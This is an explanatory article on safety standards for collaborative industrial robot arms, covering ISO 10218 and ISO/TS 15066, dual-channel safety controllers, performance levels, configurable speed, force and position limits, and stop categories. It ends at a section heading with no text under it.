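# Safety-rated speed, force and workspace limits for collaborative industrial robots

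## Industrial robots, shared workspaces and the safety standards

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that moves parts or tools in a factory. For decades, factories used fences to keep people away from these arms. Where an arm and a person share a space, limits on the arm's speed, force, position and distance from the person have to provide the protection instead.

Suppose a robot arm at an assembly bench takes brackets from a tray and hands them to a worker. A technician edits its program to save a second per cycle, and the program now commands the arm to swing towards the worker at one metre per second. The company that installed the arm had set a limit of 250 millimetres per second for that side of the bench. The safety controller, a separate part of the arm's control system, detects that the speed has passed the limit and stops the arm some way short of the worker. It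 does this by comparing the measured speed with the limit, without any information about brackets, cycle times or the technician's reasons.

The arm is a chain of rigid links connected by powered joints. The American National Standards Institute's explainer *ISO 10218-1:2025* defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically, that users can reprogram for different jobs, and that moves along at least three axes. The tool, or end-effector, is attached to the end of the arm and may be a gripper or a welding gun, for example. The task program contains the instructions for the robot's particular job. According to SIST's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the Slovenian issue of the international robot safety standard, the user normally writes the task program, while an underlying fixed control program defines what the robot is able to do.

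The speed limit at the bench is a safety function, a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers build such functions to a stated reliability, which for most industrial robots is a grade called Performance Level d. The task program, which people rewrite often and which may contain mistakes, does not have to meet that grade. The stop in the example is a protective stop, an orderly halt that the control system triggers to protect someone. It keeps the program's place so that work can resume. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button.

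### Why robots stood behind fences

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, began operating in a General Motors die-casting factory in the early 1960s. According to ANSI, it stored its commands step by step and could handle parts of up to 500 pounds. Such an arm carries out its stored movements even if someone is in the way, and a bystander is unlikely to guess where it will go next, so the simple solution was to keep everyone out while it ran.

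Fencing also made safety less dependent on the quality of the control system, because a wrong command or a failed sensor behind a fence may wreck a fixture but doesn't reach a person. However, many jobs stayed manual. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), the first international document devoted to shared workspaces, noted that companies often could not automate work that needed a person at some point, because the operator had to stay outside while the robot was active. It argued that sharing the space would combine people's skill at imprecise problems with the precision, strength and endurance of robots. Sharing the space could also improve working posture.

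When people share a robot's workspace, the control system has to provide the protection that the fence used to give. ISO therefore put great weight on the integrity of the safety-related control system, particularly where it controls speed and force. A faulty speed limit that would be a nuisance in a fenced cell could injure someone in a shared workspace.

A robot without a fence still needs safeguards. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a "robot cell" in the current vocabulary is a robot application with enough safeguarding to protect people. That safeguarding can be a fence, scanners that detect someone approaching, light curtains, or the robot's own safety functions. Roberta Nelson Shea chaired the international working group that wrote the present standard, and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for shared workspaces.

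### The standards from 2006 to 2025

The rules are in ISO 10218, a two-part international standard, and a companion document, ISO/TS 15066. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells these texts, and Part 2 alone costs 227 Swiss francs, so this section relies on published analyses, official previews and guidance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Ostrava, is the fullest analysis and compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause.

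ISO 10218 is a "type-C" standard, meaning it covers one kind of machine and takes precedence wherever it differs from the general machinery standards. It still relies heavily on those standards. For example, the 2025 edition requires manufacturers and integrators to follow the risk assessment method in ISO 12100, the general standard on that subject.

Hartmann and colleagues begin the history in 2006 with ISO 10218-1, but that standard replaced an earlier ISO 10218 from 1992. The 2006 text covered only the robot and left its installation to a second part still in preparation. It added, among other things, requirements for the performance of safety-related control systems and criteria for "collaborating" robots. In *News About Changes in Robot Standards* (2007), Jeff Fryman, then director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, told American users what to expect. He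 did not think the change was dramatic, since it mostly brought international requirements up to what the American standard had demanded since 1999. But the new standard went further in a few places. It allowed safety-rated axis limiting, in which an installer could rely on software in the robot's controller to restrict the robot's movement if that software met specific criteria. It also gave guidance for workspaces that a robot and a human share.

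The 2006 edition also defines a limiting device as one that restricts the robot's space by stopping all motion and that is, in the wording SIST reproduced, "independent of the control programme and the task programmes". The definition concerns position and does not mention speed, but the same principle applies to the case at the bench.

In 2011 ISO revised Part 1 and published Part 2 for the first time. The new Part 1, which Britain's standards body issued as BSI's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for industrial robots Part 1* (2011), added requirements for limiting a robot's power and force, and a kind of stop that leaves the drive power on. Part 2, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for industrial robots — Part 2* (2011), covered assembling robots into working systems and included a clause on collaborative operation. That clause listed four collaborative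 methods but gave no detail on how to carry them out. Hartmann and colleagues overstate the gap when they write in their introduction that the 2011 edition did not address collaborative robotics, since their own comparison finds the four methods listed there. Lasse Kieffer of Universal Robots, a member of the committee that wrote the 2016 document, was about right when he said in Drives & Controls that collaborative robots were still new in 2011 and that the standard did not treat them in detail.

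ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gave a formula for how far a moving robot must stay from a person and a table of force and pressure limits for 29 areas of the body. TS stands for "technical specification", a rank below a full standard. In Control Design's report on a safety conference in Cincinnati, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Nelson Shea described such a document as voluntary, the consensus of its committee, and "not quite ready for primetime". ISO also warned in the specification that it expected the force and pressure limits to change in later editions.

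The 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), and are much longer than the previous editions. Hartmann and colleagues found that the core chapter of Part 1, on design and risk reduction, had grown to about three times its former size, and that the number of defined terms had risen from 38 to 81. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, where the 2011 edition required "just a few". The new editions cover cybersecurity for the first time, on the reasoning that an intruder who can switch off a safety function can hurt someone. They also introduce two classes of robots, with lower reliability requirements for the small, slow and weak ones.

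It is unclear whether these changes add new obligations, despite the standard's length. Nelson Shea says the largest conceptual change is making explicit what a careful reader could already infer, though every manufacturer still has gaps to close. Hartmann and colleagues think leading firms had already adopted much of it from the drafts. They expect engineering costs to rise, even for simple applications, and suggest that this could slow the spread of shared workspaces where sharing isn't strictly necessary, but they offer no cost data to support this forecast.

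Most of ISO/TS 15066 went into Part 2. Hartmann and colleagues report that the distance formula is now in a normative annex, which binds anyone claiming compliance. The table of body limits kept its values but went into an informative annex, which is formally only advisory. They argue that the table carries more weight than "informative" implies, because the binding text refers to it. The 2016 specification still exists. ISO has marked it for revision, and Nelson Shea expects it to become a separate standard eventually.

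### Manufacturer and integrator

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for the manufacturer, which builds the robot and sells it as "partly completed machinery", meaning an arm and a controller with no assigned task. Part 2 is for the integrator, which combines the robot with a tool, workpieces, a task program and safeguards, and is responsible for the safety of the resulting system.

The work is split this way because most of the danger depends on how the robot is used. A manufacturer can't know whether a customer will fit a gripper or a saw. Hartmann and colleagues show that the 2025 edition made the division clearer. The list of significant hazards in Part 1 shrank from ten groups to seven, because noise and hazards from the surroundings and from other equipment are now handled entirely at integration.

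At the bench, the manufacturer is responsible for whether the speed limit works and how reliably. The integrator is responsible for choosing 250 millimetres per second, for the sharp edges on the bracket, and for whether the worker has room to step back. The integrator needs good data to choose well, so Part 1 now requires the manufacturer to document every safety function, including its reliability and response time. Part 2 requires the integrator to give the user a handbook for the whole cell.

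Companies do not always fit these roles. Part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, including the many factories that buy an arm and install it themselves. Nelson Shea warns that these factories may assume it doesn't concern them. Under the 2011 edition of Part 2, responsibilities could already overlap, and one requirement could apply to several parties. According to ANSI, the American version of the 2025 standard adds a third part for the users of robot cells.

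Both parts are written for industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO's list of exclusions includes medical, military and household robots, and service robots that the public can approach. If a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard covers the arm but not the hazards of the platform's travel.

### From "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application"

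Manufacturers market certain light arms with rounded edges and built-in force limits as collaborative robots, or cobots. The 2016 specification had "Collaborative robots" in its title, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) does not use the term. The committee points this out in the introduction, where it writes, "Only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application." The application includes the robot, tool, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery.

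Nelson Shea had given the reason at the Cincinnati conference nine years earlier, as Control Design reported. Nelson Shea said that even a "wimpy" robot, one so weak or so well limited that a bump from it does no harm, is not an acceptable collaborative application if it handles a knife, and needs proper guarding. The arm's force limit may work perfectly, but a force that is harmless through a padded surface can cut when it acts through a blade. No one can judge the application from the arm's certificate alone, because the manufacturer issues it before anyone has chosen the tool.

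The size of the load is also a poor guide to risk. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) contrasts a small, harmful load such as a hot metal bolt with a large, harmless one such as a box of paper tissues. ISO also notes that the safety functions behind a collaborative application may be part of the robot, come from a separate protective device, or combine the two. A large and powerful arm can therefore share a space with people if sensors around it stop it before anyone can touch it.

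The change in wording matters because a buyer who believes that the arm itself is "collaborative" may skip the risk assessment. The term applies only to the finished application, so the buyer still has to do that assessment.

### The techniques for sharing a space

The 2025 edition of Part 2 sets out three techniques under the heading of collaborative applications:

- In hand-guided control (HGC), a person leads the arm by hand, and it moves only as that person directs.
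- Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it.
- Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact, but keeps its force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body.

The editions before 2025 had a fourth technique, the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and stays halted, with its drive power on, until the person leaves. The 2025 text treats this as a stop followed by monitored standstill, a safety function that checks that the powered robot does not move. Some summaries of the new edition, such as Manufacturing Dive's, still list four techniques.

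An integrator can use more than one of these methods in the same cell. At the bench, SSM could slow the arm as the worker approaches, and PFL could limit the force of any contact as the bracket is handed over. The choice affects production time as well as cost, since an arm that may touch people usually has to move slowly. For work that needs higher speeds, Hartmann and colleagues expect that SSM, or simply keeping people and robots apart, will often remain the better option.

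## The safety controller and its separation from the task program

The arm at the bench has a standard controller in addition to the safety controller. The standard controller runs the task program and drives the joints. The speed limit protects the worker only if the safety controller keeps working when the task program contains a mistake or the standard controller develops a fault.

Universal Robots' patent *Safety system for industrial robot*, first filed in Denmark in 2014, describes one way to achieve this. The arms on sale may differ from the patented design, but the company's *Safety FAQ*, last updated in May 2026, confirms that every Universal Robots arm has two safety channels in its hardware.

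### One control cycle

When the edited program commands the fast swing towards the worker, the standard controller plans a path, calculates the angle each joint should have at each moment, and commands the motors, all without involving the safety controller. A gear in each joint converts the motor's fast rotation into a slower, stronger rotation of the arm.

The safety controller first reads two position sensors in each joint, one on the motor side of the gear and one on the arm side. It processes them in two channels that run on separate microprocessors. The arm-side channel reads the joint angle directly, while the motor-side channel counts the motor's turns and divides by the gear ratio. If the ratio is 100 to 1, for example, 25 turns of the motor should move the joint by a quarter of a turn, or 90 degrees. If the arm-side sensor shows 70 degrees, then a sensor, the gear or one of the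 channels has failed, and the safety controller stops the arm without needing to find out which.

Each channel also estimates speed, from the change in position over a short interval:

speed ≈ (position now − position at the last reading) ÷ time between readings

To calculate the tool's speed, the channel first uses all the joint angles and a software model of the arm's geometry to find the position of the tool centre point (TCP), the reference point on the tool. If the TCP has moved 4 millimetres in 8 milliseconds, its speed is 500 millimetres per second, twice the limit at the bench.

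Force takes more calculation because the design has no force sensor at the tool. The patent describes torque sensors such as strain gauges as unsuitable for a reliable safety system. Instead, the safety controller calculates the torque that each joint should exert, given its position, its speed and the distribution of mass in the arm. It also estimates the torque from the current in each motor. It can work out the force at the tool from the joint torques.

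Both channels compare their values with each other and with the limits. If they disagree, or if a value exceeds its limit, the arm goes to its safe state. Either channel can cut the power on its own, and each uses a different method. Loss of power also releases a ratchet in the joint, which engages a friction ring on the motor shaft and brakes the shaft. If the power supply fails, the arm therefore stops instead of swinging freely.

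In many stops the arm brakes with its own motors before it loses power, and the safety controller checks that it is slowing down. Universal Robots' *Safety Function (SF) Descriptions* (2018), which covers an older generation of arms, describes how the controller cuts power if it isn't. When someone presses the emergency stop, all joints receive a command to stop, and each of the safety controller's two microprocessors starts its own 524-millisecond timer. When the time is up, each microprocessor independently initiates the removal of power. A joint that failed to respond to the stop command would lose power about half a second later, even if one microprocessor had also failed.

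### What is separate and what is shared

The safety controller's checks run in their own software, so a mistake in the task program can't alter them. Its limits are in their own configuration, so a technician who changes the speed of a movement doesn't change the speed limit. It can also cut power without relying on the standard controller.

A safety controller can share hardware with the robot controller. *Taming the robot* (Kock, Bredahl and colleagues, 2006), an article in the robot maker ABB's company journal, describes an early example called SafeMove. Before SafeMove, installers limited an arm's range with metal cams that tripped position switches on its axes. SafeMove replaced these with a safety-rated computer that monitored position and speed. The computer worked independently of the robot controller but sat in the same cabinet and used the same position sensors that the robot controller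 used to steer the arm.

Because the two computers shared sensors, a faulty sensor would give both the same wrong value. ABB therefore had SafeMove check the signals for plausibility and compare them with a separate model of the arm's mechanics. The arm also had to visit a switch at a known place in the cell, typically once every 24 hours, to confirm that the two computers were still synchronized. These checks make a shared sensor more acceptable, but they are less direct than a separate sensor on the other side of the gear.

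ABB (2017) later replaced the SafeMove computer with a small board that plugs into the robot's main computer but stays independent of the application running there. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2022) lists several ways to build two channels for a robot controller, including putting two safety processors outside the main processor, or integrating one channel into it and leaving the other outside.

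The two controllers can also share a power supply, provided that losing it leads to a stop. An overvoltage is more worrying because it could damage both channels at once. The controllers also share the mechanical brakes, which is why SafeMove included an automatic brake test. They can exchange information too. With SafeMove, the task program could read the safety inputs and outputs and respond, for instance by pausing its work. The separation depends on the task program having no way to raise a limit, switch off a comparison or restore power that a safety channel has cut.

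### Where the safety function ends

An arm may do several useful things when it touches someone, but only some of them are safety functions. Universal Robots' current manual for its arms, the *Safety Functions Table*, includes an example. When the arm presses on something hard enough to trigger the force limit, it stops and then moves back to where it was before it exceeded the limit. Someone with a pinched hand might value this "back-off" most, but the standard controller carries it out, and according to the manual it isn't part of the safety function.

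The integrator can therefore count on the arm stopping, but a sound risk assessment has to assume that it may stay where it stopped, with the hand still underneath. For arms that may touch people, *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), requires that a trapped person always have some means of getting free, such as a switch that releases the mechanical brakes.

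The same guidance applies this reasoning to the tests in which integrators have the arm press or strike a measuring device to check whether contact is tolerable. DGUV does not let them rely on any limit on force or speed that isn't a safety function. They must either switch such limits off for the test or assume the worst case, meaning the highest force, speed and reach the arm could have without them.

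Suppose the task program at the bench moves the bracket past the worker's hand at 100 millimetres per second, while the safety limit is 250. The integrator has to measure the contact force at 250, because the technician could raise the programmed speed to that limit without the safety controller reacting. A test at 100 would probably pass comfortably, but it wouldn't cover this change. If the force at 250 is too high, the integrator has to lower the safety limit or fit a softer tool, rather than rely on a promise to keep the program slow.

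Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the safety system does not protect the end-effector or monitor its functioning or its cable. When a light curtain or scanner triggers a protective stop, the electrical outputs to the tool keep their state. This helps a gripper hold its load, but a rotating tool that runs from those outputs could keep turning after the arm has stopped, so the integrator would need a further safety function to stop it.

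### Performance Level d, Category 3 and the failure rate

Engineers grade a safety function partly by how often it fails dangerously, which means that it would not act when someone needed it. A fault that stops the arm needlessly doesn't count. The measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, divides the scale into five Performance Levels:

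| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 333,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 10 million hours |

Some documents give a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) instead, from the parallel standard IEC 62061. SIL 2 corresponds roughly to PL d.

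The Performance Level grades the result, while the category describes the structure that produces it. In Category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, as in the control cycle above. Undetected faults can still accumulate and disable the function, so the channels have to detect faults as well as tolerate them.

Suppose each of the two channels fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, independently of the other. If neither is ever checked, each has about a 16% chance of having failed by the end of a 20-year service life (175,200 hours), and the chance that both have failed is about 2.6%. Averaged over the 20 years, this is roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, only about seven times lower than the rate for a single channel.

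Now suppose that a daily test catches every fault and stops the arm. The safety function would then be lost only if both channels failed within the same 24 hours. The probability of this is about (24 × 10⁻⁶)², or 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per day, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. This is several thousand times lower than for the unchecked pair, with the same hardware.

Real checks miss some faults. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect, with each kind of failure weighted by how often it occurs:

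DC = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

The comparison between the arm-side and motor-side channels is a diagnostic of this kind. It runs continuously, so it soon detects a fault that makes the channels disagree.

Universal Robots gives a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each of its safety functions, all of which are PL d with Category 3. This is equivalent to an average of more than 5.5 million hours between dangerous failures, or about 630 years of continuous running. The figure is a failure rate during the arm's service life, not a prediction that an arm will last that long. In a fleet of 100,000 arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, any one safety function would fail dangerously fewer than 36 times a year on average. Most of these failures would probably hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the way when the arm should have stopped.

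This PFH ceiling is a design value that engineers calculate from the structure, the diagnostics and the expected failure rates of parts, not from failures counted in factories. Its accuracy therefore depends on those inputs. According to the manual, the company updated its PFH values to allow "greater design flexibility for supply chain resilience", so the ceiling leaves room for substituting components.

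### Adding up a chain

A safety function often extends beyond the robot. For example, a laser scanner near the floor may detect an approaching worker and signal the arm to stop. The protection is lost if either the scanner or the robot's stop function fails dangerously. For failures this rare, the dangerous failure rate of the whole safety function is the sum of the two rates.

SICK's *MICS3-CBAZ40EN1* (2026), the data sheet for one such scanner, gives a PFH of 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, with PL d, Category 3 and a service life of 20 years. Together with the robot:

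1.8 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is one dangerous failure in about 3.8 million hours, still within the range for PL d. If the signal passes through a separate safety relay or programmable safety controller, that device's PFH must be added to the sum. A chain of components can therefore have a lower performance level than any of its parts.

The lowest-rated part of a safety function also limits the performance level (PL) of the whole. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) of Inail, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, consider a protective stop that depends on a PL b function in the robot and a PL c function in the tool. If the individual failure rates are unknown, the combination can reach PL b at most.

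A Performance Level (PL) therefore applies to a particular safety function, such as "stop the arm when someone crosses this line", rather than to a whole product. It covers the whole path from the sensor to the removal of power or the monitored standstill. One machine can have functions with different grades and others with no grade, such as the back-off. Even manufacturers use the shorthand of rating a whole robot. In its FAQ, Universal Robots says at one point that its robots are certified to PL d and elsewhere, more accurately, that their safety functions are. An integrator can find the numbers for the sum in the manufacturer's documentation, which, according to Hartmann and colleagues, must list the Performance Level, PFH and diagnostic coverage of each function.

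### Class I and Class II robots

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with Category 3, or an equivalent, for the safety functions of all industrial robots, however small. A robot belongs to Class I, the lower of the two classes in the 2025 edition, only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The moving parts of the arm weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- The tool centre point can reach no more than 250 millimetres per second.
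- The arm can exert no more than 50 newtons in a standard test.

Every other robot is in Class II, which will include the great majority. Class I safety functions need only PL b. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a manufacturer can achieve PL b with a single unmonitored channel.

The conditions refer to what the arm can physically do without any safety function. Limiting the speed of the arm at the bench to 250 millimetres per second would not qualify it as Class I, since it can move at a metre per second if the limit fails. A Class I robot would stay at or below 250 millimetres per second even then. The lower grade makes sense because a Class I arm is still light, slow and weak when a safety function fails.

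Ferraro and colleagues trace the 50-newton figure to a study of pain at the University of Mainz, which found higher thresholds at every body part tested. They also point out that the test is inconsistent, because one passage in the standard assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 square centimetres, while a table specifies measurement with at least 1 square centimetre. For the same force, halving the area doubles the pressure.

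Hartmann and colleagues expect the new class to make safety cheaper for small robots, but some of the cost may only shift to the integrator. If the application is risky enough to need PL c or PL d, perhaps because of the tool, a PL b stop in the robot isn't sufficient, and the integrator has to add an independent external safety function or find a robot with a higher-rated stop. Ferraro and colleagues complain that the standard gives no guidance on which Class I robots would suit high-risk work.

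Class II robots still need PL d, but the 2025 edition relaxes the structural rule. The manufacturer can either use Category 3 or show a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. Ferraro and colleagues note that this permits Category 2, in which a single channel performs the safety function and a separate device tests it at intervals. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview published by the Austrian controller maker KEBA before the standard was final, product manager Markus Winter asked whether single-channel safety would now come to robotics.

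The PFH threshold is less than half the highest rate that PL d allows, so the alternative is numerically stricter. But Category 3 guarantees that one fault will not disable the function, and this guarantee doesn't depend on failure data. With Category 2, a fault that appears just after a test can leave the function disabled until the next test. Universal Robots is keeping its two channels, although its PFH is already well below the threshold. Its arms are still certified to the 2011 edition, and it plans to have them certified to the new one by January 2027.

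Part 2, which covers finished applications, is more flexible still. Matthias Umbreit, who works on the ISO robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Part 2 largely drops the blanket requirement. An annex now proposes a default level for each safety function, such as PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. A designer who departs from a default must carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

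### What independence does and does not cover

The case for the safety controller is strongest for random hardware faults. If a sensor drifts or a transistor fails in one channel, the other channel detects the difference or stops the arm itself. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur and summarise the result as a PFH. Failures that affect both channels are much harder to quantify.

In the earlier example, two channels each failed once in a million hours, and with the daily test, independent failures disabled both at a rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. If 2% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both at once, such as overheating, these shared failures occur at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 800 times as often. Once the channels check each other well, shared failures account for nearly all the remaining risk in this example, but the 2% figure has the weakest evidence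 behind it. ISO 13849-1 handles common causes mainly through a checklist. The designer scores points for precautions such as physical separation, different technologies and overvoltage protection, and needs 65 out of 100. A passing score is evidence of sensible precautions, but it doesn't measure how often shared failures happen.

The Universal Robots patent addresses common-cause failures by having two independent teams write the software for the two channels, using different compilers, so that one bug is less likely to appear in both. However, both of the joint's position sensors are on a single circuit board, on opposite sides. The company presents this as an advantage, and it may well be, but heat, moisture or a hard knock could still affect both sensors at once.

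Separate teams are also little help if the specification is wrong, because both will build the same mistake. The company's arms monitor speed at the tool centre point and at the elbow. The manual treats this as equivalent to monitoring the whole arm, since no section between those points can move faster than its ends. That reasoning doesn't cover anything beyond the tool centre point. If the gripper holds a long bracket that sticks out past it, the far corner can move faster than anything the safety controller measures, even when both channels are working correctly.

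Wrong parameters have the same effect. Suppose the integrator enters a tool length of 150 millimetres when the real tool measures 300. If the last joint swings the tool at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, both channels calculate a tip speed of 150 millimetres per second, but the real speed is 300, which is over the limit. Because the channels agree, the comparison between them detects no error, and the PFH is unchanged. A checksum on the settings can reveal that someone has altered a value, but not that the value was wrong from the start. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) now has separate clauses on setting the tool centre point and the payload, and Universal Robots lists the payload's mass and centre of gravity among the new safety parameters.

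The task program still affects safety when the safety controller is separate. Suppose the technician leaves every speed unchanged but moves the place where the arm sets down the bracket, so that the arm now descends beside a steel post. A hand that the arm would previously have pushed aside can now get caught against the post, even though the arm stays within its speed and position limits. The force limit still applies, but the integrator may have chosen it for a bump in free space, not a trapped hand. DGUV therefore includes program changes among the reasons to measure contact forces and pressures again.

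## Limits on speed, position and stopping

The speed limit at the bench is one of about ten limits that an integrator can set on a current robot arm. Universal Robots' safety functions table and its *Configurable Safety Functions* describe what each limit on its arms measures and how precisely it works. Other makes are broadly similar. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), most manufacturers already offered safe monitoring of speed, position and standstill ten years before the present standard.

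| Limit | What the safety controller checks | What happens near the limit | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Angle of each joint, against an upper and a lower bound | The arm slows in time to stop | None listed |
| Joint speed | Turning speed of each joint | The arm slows | 1.15° per second |
| Safety planes | Position of the tool, and optionally the elbow, against up to eight flat boundaries | The arm slows in time to stop | 40 mm |
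| Tool orientation | Tilt of the tool away from an allowed direction | The arm slows in time to stop | 3° |
| Tool and elbow speed | Speed at the elbow, the tool flange and chosen points on the tool | The arm slows | 50 mm/s |
| Force | Force that the tool or elbow exerts on something it clamps | The joints hold back their torque | 25 N |
| Momentum | Mass times velocity, for the whole arm | The arm slows | 3 kg·m/s |
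| Power | Torque times turning speed, added up over all joints | The motors get less current, but the speed stays the same | 10 W |
| Stopping time | Time the arm would need to stop from its present motion | The arm slows | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | Distance the arm would travel while stopping | The arm slows | 40 mm |

Slowing down near a limit lets production continue. If the arm passes the limit anyway, the safety controller stops it and removes drive power.

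The limits overlap because no single one covers every hazard. A tool speed limit, for example, does not restrain every joint. In certain poses, called singularities, a small movement of the tool requires a joint to turn very fast, so part of the arm can swing quickly while the tool moves slowly. The joint speed limit restrains that motion. Universal Robots also considers this limit the setting that most affects how much energy reaches a person on contact.

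A speed limit is also the same for an empty gripper and a loaded one, although the loaded one hits harder. The momentum limit accounts for mass, which makes it useful for brief impacts, but it is fairly coarse. Ten kilograms moving at one metre per second have a momentum of 10 kg·m/s, and the tolerance is nearly a third of that.

The force limit is for clamping, when the arm presses a hand against something solid. The safety controller continuously calculates how much torque each joint can exert without the force at the tool or elbow exceeding the limit. According to Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*, the one exception is that the three wrist joints can exceed the force limit if someone disables their separate clamping-torque limit, which is on by default. The right force setting depends on which part of the body the arm might clamp.

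Power is force times speed, so a limit of 100 watts allows a push of 400 newtons at 250 millimetres per second but only 100 newtons at one metre per second, leaving aside the work of moving the arm itself. For this limit, the payload counts as part of the robot rather than its surroundings. Each joint also has a factory-set torque limit that users cannot change.

### Setting a limit with its tolerance

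Suppose the risk assessment at the bench finds that the tool must never approach the worker faster than 250 millimetres per second. The integrator could simply enter 250, but the tolerance is 50. Universal Robots does not specify in its summary table whether the true speed may lie above the setting, below it or both. The table also states that the arm will not exceed the setting, which suggests that the tolerance lies below. An integrator who can't confirm this has to assume the worse case:

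250 mm/s (setting) + 50 mm/s (tolerance) = 300 mm/s (possible speed)

The kinetic energy of a moving mass grows with the square of its speed, so a tool at 300 millimetres per second has 44% more energy than one at 250. The cautious setting is therefore 200, which keeps the true speed at or below 250.

The tolerance can also cause needless stops. If the safety controller may react at up to 50 millimetres per second below the set limit, it could stop the arm at 150 millimetres per second. A task program that has to run without interruption should command no more than that, which is 60% of the speed the risk assessment allows. A measurement on the real arm may justify a higher setting.

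The tolerance is a fixed amount, so it matters most for slow work near people. It is a fifth of a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, but only a thirtieth of a limit of 1,500 millimetres per second.

### The spaces around a robot

Joint limits and safety planes confine the arm to part of its reach. The standards distinguish several spaces:

- The maximum space is everything that the arm, its tool and its workpiece could sweep through.
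- The restricted space is the part of the maximum space within which limiting devices keep the robot.
- The operating space is the part that the task program actually uses.
- The safeguarded space is the area that fences, scanners or other safeguards protect.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition renames the safeguarded space "protected space", but ISO still uses "safeguarded space" in the English text.

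OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, says the restricted space extends to the farthest point the robot can reach after a limiting device has acted, so the space includes the arm's stopping distance.

Suppose the arm at the bench can reach 1,100 millimetres from its base, including the gripper and bracket, and safety planes keep it within 800. The task program uses only 600, but the technician can extend the operating space up to 800 by editing the program. An edit could therefore send the arm into a fence at 700 millimetres, even though the current program never brings it that far. For this reason, ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells* warns that the operating space is not a safe limitation. DGUV explains that under the 2011 edition, an integrator may not normally place a fence inside the restricted space unless the fence is strong enough to serve as the limiting device.

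Practice has sometimes been less strict. DGUV describes how carmakers and their suppliers classify the areas outside the fence by how long people spend there. Where people spend more than an hour or two a day, such as at permanent workstations, these companies add measures against a robot leaving its programmed path. For traffic routes and storage areas, they rely on the task program and the fence.

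### Mechanical stops and software limits

A mechanical stop is a solid block that a moving axis runs into. It needs no sensor or software, so entering a wrong value cannot disable it. The 2011 edition required manufacturers to make it possible to fit such stops to at least the robot's main axis. Stops are easy to mount, but DGUV finds that on existing cells they usually restrict the arm so much that production suffers.

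A software limit is a boundary that the safety controller checks by calculation. It can follow the shape of the job more closely, for example by keeping the tool behind a slanting plane that no block on a single axis could reproduce. But it depends on correct sensors and settings, and on the arm braking early enough. On Universal Robots' arms, the limits on joint position, planes and orientation allow for the expected stopping distance, so the arm slows before it reaches them. Installers using the older position switches had to allow for this distance by placing each switch well inside the boundary.

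The 2025 edition has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic limiting. Dynamic limiting changes the permitted space while the robot works. An integrator might use it to keep the arm on the left half of a table while a worker loads the right half, then swap sides.

### Stop categories

An arm can stop in three ways, which the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 numbers from 0 to 2:

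- In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts drive power at once and the mechanical brakes halt the arm.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm to a halt, and the controller then cuts the power.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm to a halt and hold it there with the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. On Universal Robots' arms it is category 1, while a protective stop triggered by a light curtain or scanner is category 2. If the arm exceeds a limit or a fault appears, the stop is category 0 or 1. Cutting the power is safe for an arm whose brakes hold it in place, but a robot that needs power to stay upright would fall.

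A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment and works even if the motor electronics have failed. However, DGUV notes that it wears the brakes, which makes the system less safe. A category 1 stop causes less wear but relies on drive electronics that are not normally safety components. If they fail during the stop, the arm may coast or even accelerate. DGUV considers such a failure unlikely, because the same electronics run all day and a fault would probably show up in production first. DGUV still requires a timed power cut as a backup, like the 524-millisecond timers on older Universal Robots arms.

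### Monitored standstill and the restart interlock

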